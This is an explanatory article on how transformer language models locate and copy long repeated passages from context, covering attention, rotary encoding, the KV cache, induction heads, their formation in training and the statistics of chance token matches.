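# How transformers find and copy long repeated passages from a few matching tokens

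## How a transformer reads its own context

A transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. These models write by predicting text one piece at a time, basing each prediction on their context, which consists of the documents, questions and earlier output currently available to the model. When a passage from early in the context begins to repeat, a transformer can often reproduce the rest word for word, even if the two occurrences are many pages apart.

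Suppose an early clause in a long supply contract reads "The supplier shall indemnify the purchaser against losses arising from late delivery of the pumps listed in Schedule 3." About 20,000 tokens later (a token is a word, part of a word or a single character), a letter attached to the contract starts to quote the clause, and the text so far ends at "The supplier shall indemnify the purchaser". In contracts generally, dozens of continuations would be possible, but a capable model with the whole file in its context will usually put most of the probability on "against", then on "losses", and so on through the rest of the clause.

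Tests with planted strings show that quite small models can do this. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) hid a five-digit key in filler text after the words "The pass key is" and ended the prompt with the same four words. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, gave the right digits in all 60 trials, including some with the key 29,450 tokens back. The filler was repetitive, which makes the key easier to find. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) planted three decoys of the same form beside the target. Mistral-7B, another open model of that size, answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens away, provided the question repeated the exact word that identified the item.

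The pump clause exists only in the context, so the model has to find it there rather than recall it from training data. By contrast, a model may recite a famous speech because its weights, the numbers fixed in training, encode the speech.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Mistral 7B has 32,000 and Qwen2.5-7B has 151,643. In the news text that Kannekanti and colleagues counted, an English sentence came to between 27 and 29 tokens in these two models. The 20,000-token gap in the contract is therefore roughly 700 sentences long.

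At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary being the next one. To produce text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Copying a clause of 25 tokens therefore takes 25 predictions in a row, each of which could go wrong, because the model has no operation for pasting in a block of text. Surprisal measures how well the model predicted a token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives 0.7 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9.

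Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers the model looks up for that token. In Mistral 7B the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B, and each layer reads the vector and adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and each position has its own. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one learned vector per vocabulary token, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

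A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so it can transform the information already there but cannot bring in any from other positions. Attention moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a transformer that has no layers. This model predicts from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At the word "purchaser", it would make the same prediction whatever the contract had said 20,000 tokens earlier.

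### Attention as matching

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and returns a mixture of the values in which the best-matching positions count most. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the first transformer on this operation. For the query at position $i$, the output $o_i$ is

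$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{\ell\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a query or key (128 in Mistral 7B). The sums run only up to $i$ because a language model may not look at tokens that come later. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the network with gradients too small to learn from.

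The fraction on the right is the softmax function. It turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Because it exponentiates the scores, a modest lead in score becomes a large ratio between weights. Suppose that 20,000 tokens in a long document all score zero after scaling, and one further token scores higher. With a score of 5, that token receives less than 1 percent of the weight; with 10 it receives about half, and with 15 more than 99 percent. A head can therefore read a single token out of a long contract, with little weight on the others, only if that token scores far higher than the rest. The lead it needs grows with the length of the text.

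Mistral 7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer. Each head adds its result to the residual stream independently. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head uses queries and keys to determine where it reads, and that this is separable from what it writes to the stream through its values and output matrix. This matters for copying because the token the model should predict next is not the one it has just seen. Induction heads rely on this separation to look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever token followed it.

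### Word order and rotary encoding

The formula above does not include position. If the earlier tokens changed places, along with their keys and values, a single head would return exactly the same output, so it could not distinguish "the supplier shall indemnify the purchaser" from "the purchaser shall indemnify the supplier". Tokens cannot attend to those after them, so later tokens have access to more of the text than earlier ones. This provides some information about order, and in principle a deep network could recover positions from that alone. However, the known proof relies on a theorem about what networks of unlimited size can approximate, which Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) regard as a practical limitation in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*. Designers therefore supply the position explicitly. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through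 the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the most common way to do this with the usual forms of attention is rotary position encoding, or RoPE.

RoPE groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head takes the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score depends only on the content of the two vectors and the distance between the tokens. Each pair rotates at its own rate. Oskin likens a key in Mistral-7B to 64 clock hands, of which the fastest completes a turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million. The fast hands can distinguish a token from its neighbours, while the slow ones have barely moved after 20,000 tokens, so their contribution to the score depends mostly on content.

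A common argument for RoPE was that it makes attention fade with distance, which would make it harder to copy from far back in a long document such as a contract. Barbero and colleagues show that attention need not fade. For any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance, and with random queries and keys, the average score does not decay with distance.

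### What the model keeps: the KV cache

No token attends to anything after it, so its keys and values never change once the model has computed them. Serving software stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them for every new token. For each token, the cache holds one key and one value per key-value head in every layer. In many models, several query heads share one key-value head to save memory; in Mistral 7B, the ratio is four to one. The cache size per token is 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number. This comes to 56 KiB for Qwen2.5-7B, 128 KiB for Mistral 7B, and 512 KiB for the original LLaMA 7B, where each query head has its own key-value head.

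At those sizes, the cache entries for the 20,000 tokens between the two quotations take up about 1.1 GiB in Qwen2.5-7B, although the same English text would fit in a file of under 100 kilobytes. The cache keeps separate entries for every token rather than a summary of the contract, so a later query can still pick out any token of the first clause.

An attention head can read earlier tokens only if they are within its reach, as an experiment by Kannekanti and colleagues shows. The first version of Mistral 7B limits each layer to a sliding window of the last 4,096 tokens. When the pass key was up to 4,089 tokens from the end of the prompt, the model retrieved it in all 72 trials. From 4,098 tokens outwards it failed in all 62, even though stacked layers can in theory relay information across many windows, up to about 131,000 tokens in this model. When the researchers switched the window off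 without changing the weights, the model succeeded at every distance they tried in prompts of 8,000 tokens. To retrieve an exact string, a head in this model apparently has to attend to the original tokens directly.

### How much there is to copy

Language models are trained to predict the next token, and many of these tokens have already appeared in the context. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) train models with an extra component for copying. They report that about 60 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages often used for training, have already appeared earlier in their 4,000-token context. Tokens recur because documents return to the same people and events, speakers repeat one another's words, and program code keeps referring to the same variables.

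The figure overstates the need for long-range lookup because it counts every "the" and every comma. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) give a better idea of that need in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*. They sampled 220,000 tokens from books, with up to 8,000 tokens of preceding text for each. Around 22,000 of the sampled tokens, or about one in ten, had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, so they could be copied only from that far back. Another 36,000 did not occur in the preceding text at all.

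At the time, long context helped with little besides copying those distant repeats. The main model in the study, the Routing Transformer, accepted 8,192 tokens, but its overall predictions stopped improving once it had about 2,000. Tokens that it could copy only from further back kept getting easier to predict up to the full 8,000, and this benefit shrank when Sun and colleagues deleted the earlier occurrences. In a few cases, the model seemed to do slightly more than copy. It predicted the heading "Chapter V" after a "Chapter IV" 2,300 tokens earlier, and did far worse when the researchers altered that earlier numeral.

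Sun and colleagues tested whole passages by pasting a copy of the text to be predicted into the earlier context, which is almost exactly the contract case. A copy within the last 512 tokens made prediction very easy, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens away did not help. The architecture probably explains much of this, because only the top two of the model's 22 layers could select distant tokens by content, while the other twenty attended locally. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B, which finds its pass key at 29,450 tokens, has full attention in every layer.

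Ordinary transformers were already copying well over shorter distances. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, short stories in which a character writes down a list of nouns and later reads it again. They compared the average surprisal of the nouns in the first and second lists, excluding the first noun of each. When the second list was identical, surprisal fell to 2 percent of its original value. It fell only to 58 percent when the same nouns returned in a different order, so the model had retained the order as well as the words. When the nouns were new, surprisal stayed at 96 percent. Lengthening the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens made little difference.

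The ability comes from training. A transformer with random weights showed no drop in surprisal when a list was repeated, and in one with GPT-2's architecture but a smaller training corpus, surprisal fell only to 88 percent of its level on the first presentation. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled the query and key matrices of the trained GPT-2, the model lost most of its recall, and its surprisal on repeated lists of related nouns rose from 3 percent of the first-presentation level to 90 percent.

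### Locating, copying and keeping the place

To finish the quotation in the contract, a model must do three things. It must first locate the earlier passage. Somewhere in the network, a query formed at the end of "The supplier shall indemnify the purchaser" must match keys in the right clause better than it matches the other 20,000 or so keys, including those from every other sentence about suppliers and purchasers.

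The model also has to copy the next token, "against", which follows the words that the two passages share. A value vector has to carry that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position, strongly enough to outweigh whatever else the model would have predicted in a contract.

The model then has to keep its place until the end of the passage. Each new token produces new queries, which must match one token further along than the previous ones. In the pump clause, "the" occurs once before "purchaser" and once before "pumps", so a model that matched on "the" alone could jump back and quote the first half of the clause again. The model must also recognise where the quotation ends. Ordinary prose has enough distinctive neighbouring tokens to prevent most of these errors, but repetitive text does not, and even the strongest models make mistakes on it. *Frontier Language Models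 Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that models copied 1,000-token strings less accurately when the strings contained more exact repetitions. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 was given 300 identical characters to reproduce. It produced too many in one case, too few in another, and none in a third.

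## The induction circuit: match a token, copy what followed

The simplest known mechanism for this kind of copying consists of two attention heads in different layers. If the current token is A, and B came after A earlier in the context, the two heads together make B more likely as the next token. The later head is called the induction head, and the pair is called the induction circuit. This rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so the circuit can repeat a string of random tokens.

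### Why the circuit needs two heads

Suppose a model has read "A B C D X Y A", where each letter stands for a token, and should now predict B. A head in the first layer can compare only tokens and their positions. At the second A, its query can encode A, but the key it needs to match belongs to B, and B's vector does not yet encode that A came before it. The head could match the first A instead, but the value there encodes A, which is the wrong token to copy.

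One-layer models therefore copy more crudely. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, most heads attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, and made those tokens more likely. This works only for pairs that the model learned were plausible during training. It also causes a characteristic error. If a head attends from "in" back to "keep" to promote "mind", and from "at" back to "keep" to promote "bay", it will also promote "in bay" and "at mind", because the tokens it promotes when it attends to "keep" do not depend on the current token.

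### The two steps on a short sequence

The first head in the circuit is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream. It writes to different dimensions from those that hold the current token's identity, so later layers can read both. If A comes just before B, the vector at B now encodes both tokens.

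The induction head is in a later layer. Its query encodes the current token, its keys encode each token's predecessor, and its values encode the tokens themselves.

| Position | Token | Key (predecessor) | Value (token itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | A |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | B | C |
| 4 | D | C | D |
| 5 | X | D | X |
| 6 | Y | X | Y |
| 7 | A | Y | A |

At position 7 the query encodes A, and only the key at position 2 matches. The head reads the value there, which encodes B, and its output matrix turns this into a higher score for B as the next token. If the match scores 10 after scaling and the other six positions score zero, position 2 receives 99.97 percent of the attention weight.

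The token at position 2 determines only what the head copies, not whether it attends there, so the circuit can handle any pairing of A and B. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head computes its keys from the earlier head's output.

If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, but the attention weights must still add up to one. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads then attended to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector of such a token is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the prediction. A token that receives this unused attention is called an attention sink.

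*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds each token's position to the residual stream. The earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. Models with rotary encoding cannot rely on this mechanism because rotary encoding does not put positions in the residual stream.

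### How one match becomes a passage

After the model outputs B, B becomes the current token. The next query encodes B, matches the key at position 3 and retrieves C, which then retrieves D in the same way. The circuit needs no record of the passage's length or how much the model has copied, because each copied token provides the query that finds the next one. In the supply contract, "purchaser" retrieves "against", "against" retrieves "losses", and so on through the clause.

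This chain becomes unreliable when a token has had two successors. In "A B … A C … A", two keys encode A as the predecessor. They score equally, so the head divides its attention between them and promotes B and C by the same amount. More generally, suppose that $m$ of the $i$ available positions match, each with score $\lambda$, and the others score zero. The weight on each match is then

$$\alpha_{\text{match}}=\frac{e^{\lambda}}{m\,e^{\lambda}+(i-m)}$$

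which is close to $1/m$ when $\lambda$ is large. Each successor gets a boost in proportion to how often it has followed A. This is a sensible estimate for text in which each token depends only on the one before it. But a model that is copying a passage needs the particular successor that belongs to that passage, even if another is more common.

In the pump clause, this problem arises at "late delivery of the". By then the context contains "the purchaser" twice, once in each copy, and "the pumps" once. If we count only these three matches, a circuit that compares single tokens puts two thirds of its weight on "purchaser" and one third on "pumps", the correct continuation. A circuit that compares several preceding tokens can tell them apart.

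Olsson and colleagues saw a mild form of this error in a real model. They compared its predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing the repeated name "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier.

### From two-layer models to large ones

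Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the circuit in December 2021. They studied two-layer transformers with attention but no feed-forward parts, which made it feasible to trace the computation through the weights. If a head copies, attending to a token should raise that token's score, so the matrix that maps attended tokens to output scores should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The matrix that matches the current token to stored predecessors should too. All the induction heads scored very high on both tests. Elhage and colleagues caution that positive eigenvalues indicate copying only on average, since such a matrix can still lower the scores of some attended tokens.

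They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help there, yet the induction heads still attended to the correct next tokens. Repeated random tokens have since become the standard test for induction heads. Researchers compute a head's prefix-matching score, the average attention it pays to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one.

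In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues made the much broader argument that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier text, and they measured it as the drop in average surprisal from the 50th token to the 500th. Their evidence came from 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

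Olsson and colleagues obtained causal evidence in small models by removing individual heads and measuring the effect, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that each key blended a token's own key with the preceding token's key, which gave every head the information that a previous-token head normally supplies. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, developed it, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that access to the preceding token is the critical requirement.

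The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is weaker for larger models. In small models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues showed by removing heads that induction contributed to in-context learning, but they considered the evidence that it contributed most of it only suggestive. They did not run the removal experiments on their largest models, where the main evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time. They acknowledge that other combinations of heads might have formed then too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they also found a few heads that both copied random tokens and did more abstract matching, including one that attended to the corresponding words in a sentence's translation. These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they do not measure how large it is.

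### How the circuit forms in training

Induction heads appear abruptly. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the benefit of the extra context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Models of very different sizes reached much the same final level. Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed during the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

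In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared the development of copying with grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. They trained 12-layer models on ordinary text. Each test prompt contained 50 random strings, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one, and the model had to supply that string's last six tokens. Training loss levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion. Adding dropout, which randomly disables connections during training, made this rise happen earlier, at 10 billion.

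The comparison with grokking is loose because grokking experiments normally use the same task for training and testing, whereas these models trained on natural text and were tested on copying random strings. The models had also already stopped improving on Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning after about 1.85 billion tokens, so the late surge may mark when copying became reliable rather than when the circuit first appeared.

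A theoretical analysis by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, suggests why a long wait during training might end in a sudden change. They studied a two-layer transformer that sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must give its label. They proved that under idealised conditions training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space. In their experiments only three of those dimensions grew large, and each corresponds to a part of the circuit: attending to the preceding item, matching the query to it, and outputting the retrieved label.

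The parts of the circuit develop in the reverse of the order in which they run. The output part develops first. Before training, attention averages everything in the context. This average includes the correct label, so passing it to the output already reduces the loss. Matching develops next. Even with an untrained first layer, each label's vector contains a signal of its item, but the signal is so weak that learning to use it takes time proportional to $N^2$. Once matching works, training strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the preceding item, and it learns to do so quickly.

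The proof about timing assumes that all vectors are orthogonal and that only these three parameters can change. Natural text is messier, and longer contexts can have the opposite effect. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training updates, where $B$ is the number of sequences per update and $C$ the number of tokens in each. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Longer sequences reduce the number of updates needed, probably because each update then covers more tokens. They also contain more repeated pairs, which made the heads strengthen faster once they had begun to form. In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer context adds only more pairs to search through.

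The formula also implies that doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 percent but increases the number of training tokens by about 55 percent. But Lv and colleagues found that models with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates. The results may differ because Aoyama and colleagues tracked attention patterns, while Lv and colleagues required correct output.

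Tokens with several successors also affect whether the circuit forms. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same successor followed. When the same successor followed only 10 percent of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. When it followed at least 30 percent of the time, they formed even if only one token in ten was such a recurrence.

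### Training without the incentive to copy

If induction underlies in-context learning in general, a model that never learns to copy well should also be poor at other tasks it must learn from examples in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) with a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the context, they excluded the second token of the repeated pair from the training loss. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but predicting them correctly did not lower the loss. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They trained a billion-parameter model this way and another normally, with the same data and settings.

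By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at copying repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower than the normal model's. For a stricter version that also excluded near-matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, accuracy was 89 percent lower. The smaller number of training targets did not cause the drop. After 5,000 updates, a control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random scored 93.5 percent, compared with 93.7 for the normal model and 13.3 for the HAPAX model.

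Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. This suggests that the method can teach the model to avoid repetition, as well as removing the incentive to copy, because at every position that still counts towards the loss, the correct token is one that has not followed the current token before.

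Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require more than copying. In one, the prompt paired Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model had to complete Egypt with Cairo. Each prompt contained five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appeared in the examples. The researchers repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the question.

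| Type of task (number) | Normal, standard prompts | HAPAX, standard prompts | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
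| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With standard prompts, the two models performed about equally overall, and the HAPAX model did far worse only on the sentence-level tasks. The normal model's lead there depended on having the answer in the prompt. When the examples excluded the answer, its accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 percent, and the HAPAX model had the higher average in every category. Both models acquired these abilities at similar points in training, so strong induction heads do not seem to be a necessary first step.

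Induction may still matter for such tasks, since some prefix matching remained in the HAPAX model. Accuracy was also low for both models, especially in translation, and most of the results come from a single training run of each kind, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the idea that all in-context learning develops from copying.

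These results also change how to read the sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues observed. Şahin and colleagues found the same jump in their normal model when they compared surprisal at the 50th and 500th tokens. When they restricted the comparison to tokens that induction could not have predicted, the jump disappeared, and the normal and HAPAX models were statistically indistinguishable. The original measure mostly tracked the model's growing ability to copy.

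## How few matching tokens identify a passage, and how much must be stored

An induction head that matches only the current token finds every earlier occurrence of it, and a long document may contain hundreds. Matching several tokens at once leaves far fewer candidates.

### Counting chance matches

Suppose a model is looking for an earlier place where $k$ particular tokens stand in the same arrangement as they do now. Let $p_1,\dots,p_k$ be the frequencies of those tokens in text generally. If tokens occur independently, any given position matches all of them by chance with probability $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$. A token with frequency $p$ has a surprisal of $-\ln p$, so this product equals $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the summed surprisal of the matched tokens. (Surprisal here depends only on how common a token is, not on how well a model predicts it in context.) Adding up the probabilities for all $L$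 positions in the context gives the expected number of chance matches:

$$E\approx L\,e^{-S}$$

The expected number falls below one when $S$ exceeds $\ln L$. Making the context ten times as long raises this threshold by only 2.3 nats.

For one million tokens, $\ln L$ is 13.8. A single word of 15 nats, which occurs about once in 3.3 million tokens, gives about 0.3 chance matches. Four tokens of 4 nats each together give about 0.1, although each occurs about once in 55 tokens.

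| Context length | Threshold, $\ln L$ | One 4-nat token | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8.3 nats | 73 | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 20,000 | 9.9 nats | 366 | 6.7 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 18,316 | 335 | 6.1 | 0.11 |

There is still a fair risk of error when the expected number of false matches is just below one. Even at 0.3, the chance of at least one false match is about one in four. Lowering that chance to 1 percent requires $S$ to exceed $\ln L$ by 4.6 nats, so $S$ must be at least 18.4 nats for a million tokens.

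Copying also takes a separate lookup for each token. Copying the 25-token pump clause therefore multiplies the expected number of chance matches by 25, which raises the threshold by $\ln 25$, or 3.2 nats. In the 20,000-token contract, each lookup then needs about 13 nats instead of 10.

Nothing in the calculation requires the tokens to be adjacent. "Supplier", "indemnify" and "purchaser" are the second, fourth and sixth words of the clause, and a match on those three at the same spacing is as selective as a match on three neighbouring words of the same frequencies. Loose spacing costs more. If every token after the first may fall anywhere within a stretch of $w$ positions, there are more ways to match by chance:

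$$E\approx L\,w^{k-1}e^{-S}$$

With $w=30$, roughly the length of a sentence, each token after the first contributes 3.4 nats less. The four common tokens now have about 3,000 chance matches in a million tokens, so they can't identify a passage unless their spacing matches too. Two rare words of 10 nats each would still have only 0.06 chance matches, so they can identify a passage even when the model ignores their exact positions.

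### Words cluster

The independence assumption does not hold for real text. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so "States" adds little information after "United", and summing their separate surprisals overstates how selective the pair is. Words also cluster within documents. If "indemnify" occurs once in 100,000 tokens of English, the formula predicts 0.2 occurrences in a 20,000-token supply contract, but such a contract may well use the word a dozen times.

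Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, counted rare pairs of adjacent tokens that recur in the same context. They defined a pair as rare if it occurs at most 1,250 times in 10 billion tokens (at least 15.9 nats). In a context of 4,096 tokens, such a pair would have an earlier copy by chance at no more than 0.05 percent of positions. In FineWeb-Edu, 1.7 percent of all tokens were the second token of a repeated rare pair, at least 33 times the rate expected by chance.

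Common pairs recur much more often than rare ones. With documents cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens, 22.7 percent of FineWeb-Edu tokens completed a pair that had already appeared in the chunk. In part of the Pile, another large training collection, 40.8 percent of tokens did, including 3.8 percent that completed a rare pair. Most repeated pairs are too common to identify a particular passage.

A short match can be enough to predict the next token. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that for 11.2 percent of ordinary predictions, the correct next token had followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. For 3.4 percent, it had followed the same two preceding tokens. The rates were 61 and 33 percent in a group of predictions on which a small and a large model agreed closely even though similar contexts were rare in training. Copying from the context would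 explain how both models got these right. These rates don't measure how often the same short matches would have led to a wrong token.

A system that looks up passages can allow for clustering by counting frequencies in the document itself. Oskin did this in a word index for histories of up to a million tokens. The index estimates each word's surprisal from the document so far and admits only words above 15 nats, so a term that keeps recurring drops out. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. A token that has occurred once in a million has a surprisal of only about 13.8 nats, so at that length most qualifying words are probably ones that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

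The index also keeps only the last 16 occurrences of each word. Without these two rules, a lookup in a million-token document requested 200,002 tokens of text, more than the 16,384 places Oskin had set aside for retrieved passages, and covered the passage with the answer only 8 percent of the time. With them, a lookup requested between 1,700 and 2,800 tokens, coverage rose to nearly 100 percent, and the right passage ranked first. At 32,000 tokens the rules made no difference. The threshold of 15 nats is close to the 13.8 that the simple count gives, though the limit of 16 occurrences also contributed to the result.

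### Matching altered copies

A letter that quotes the pump clause might begin "The vendor shall indemnify the purchaser", with "vendor" in place of "supplier". A match on the last five words fails because they include "vendor". A five-word match that skips that position and includes the first word instead succeeds.

Biologists faced the same problem when searching DNA, where related stretches differ by scattered mutations. The widely used program BLAST first looks for short exact matches, called seeds, and then tries to extend them. Its standard seed for DNA was 11 consecutive letters. If the four letters are equally common, each matching letter provides 1.39 nats, so a seed provides 15.2 nats, almost the same as Oskin's threshold for a word.

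Ma, Tromp and Li (2002), in *PatternHunter*, also required 11 matching letters but spread them over 18 positions. In the pattern 110100110010101111, each 1 marks a position that must match and each 0 a position that the search ignores. They considered a region of 64 letters in which 70 percent agree between the two sequences:

| Pattern | Possible placements | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
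|---|---|---|---|
| 11 consecutive letters | 54 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| 11 letters over 18 positions | 47 | 0.93 | 0.466 |

The spaced pattern finds the region more often even though it has fewer hits on average. When a solid pattern shifts by one position, it still covers ten of the same eleven letters, so a mutation in any of those ten prevents a hit at both placements. Its hits therefore cluster, and a region with at least one hit has 3.6 on average, compared with 2.0 for the spaced pattern. Shifted copies of the spaced pattern share fewer positions, so when one placement fails, another is more likely to succeed.

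According to *Effects of spaced k-mers on alignment-free genotyping*, the best patterns usually have little regularity, and patterns of consecutive positions are among the worst. *Multiple spaced seeds for homology search* (2007) notes that many alignment programs, including BLAST, have adopted spaced seeds.

A search can also use several patterns at once. *Seeds for effective oligonucleotide design* gives a detection probability of 0.924 for a set of 16 patterns, each with 11 required letters, in the same test region. The set produces about 16 times as many random matches, which is equivalent to losing 2.8 nats. Shorter patterns similarly find more altered copies but also match more unrelated text.

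The comparison with language models is limited because a DNA search needs only one hit anywhere in a region and can then align the rest, whereas a model that copies text has to find the right position for every token. A fixed spacing also tolerates substituted words but not inserted ones. If the letter has "shall fully indemnify" instead of "shall indemnify", every word after "fully" is one place further from the words before it, and a spaced pattern that crosses the insertion fails just as a solid one does.

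### Copying by n-gram lookup

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, described how a transformer could copy a string by matching n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each position in the source after the first $n$, it computes a key from the $n$ preceding tokens and stores the token at that position as the value.
2. It copies the first $n$ tokens directly from the start of the source.
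3. For every later token, it computes a query from the last $n$ tokens of the output, finds the identical key and outputs the value stored with it.

With $n=1$ this is essentially the induction rule, which cannot choose between two successors of the same token. Matching a longer n-gram often resolves the ambiguity. For example, in "catcot", both "a" and "o" follow "c", but only "o" follows "tc".

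Jelassi and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers can carry out the algorithm. In the first layer, each of several heads averages the token vectors in a window of a different length ending at the current position. Let $h_m$ be the average over the last $m$ tokens. Subtracting two of these averages, suitably scaled, recovers the vector of the token $t$ places back:

$$(t+1)\,h_{t+1}-t\,h_t=x_{i-t}$$

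The feed-forward part combines these vectors into a key from the preceding $n$ tokens and a query from the latest $n$. A single head in the second layer then compares queries with keys, without using position. Each matching token adds 1 to the score, so the right place scores $n$. At any other place at least one token differs, so the score is at most $n-1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions that encode a token. Multiplying all scores by a large enough constant makes the softmax put nearly all the weight on the right place.

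The proof covers strings of up to $D^n$ tokens, where $D$ is the size of the vocabulary. The vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to $n\log D$, so the network can stay small even for very long strings. It makes errors only if the source contains the same n-gram twice. For strings of random tokens, Jelassi and colleagues bounded the probability of this:

$$P(\text{repeated n-gram})<L^2D^{-n}$$

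In a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size $D$, two given places hold the same n-gram with probability $D^{-n}$. There are fewer than $L^2$ pairs of places, so the expected number of chance matches is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. Each random token carries $\ln D$ nats of surprisal, so $D^{-n}$ equals $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the summed surprisal of the n-gram. For a single lookup among $L$ candidates, $S$ has to exceed $\ln L$ to make a chance match unlikely. For $L$ lookups with $L$ candidates each, it has to exceed $2\ln L$.

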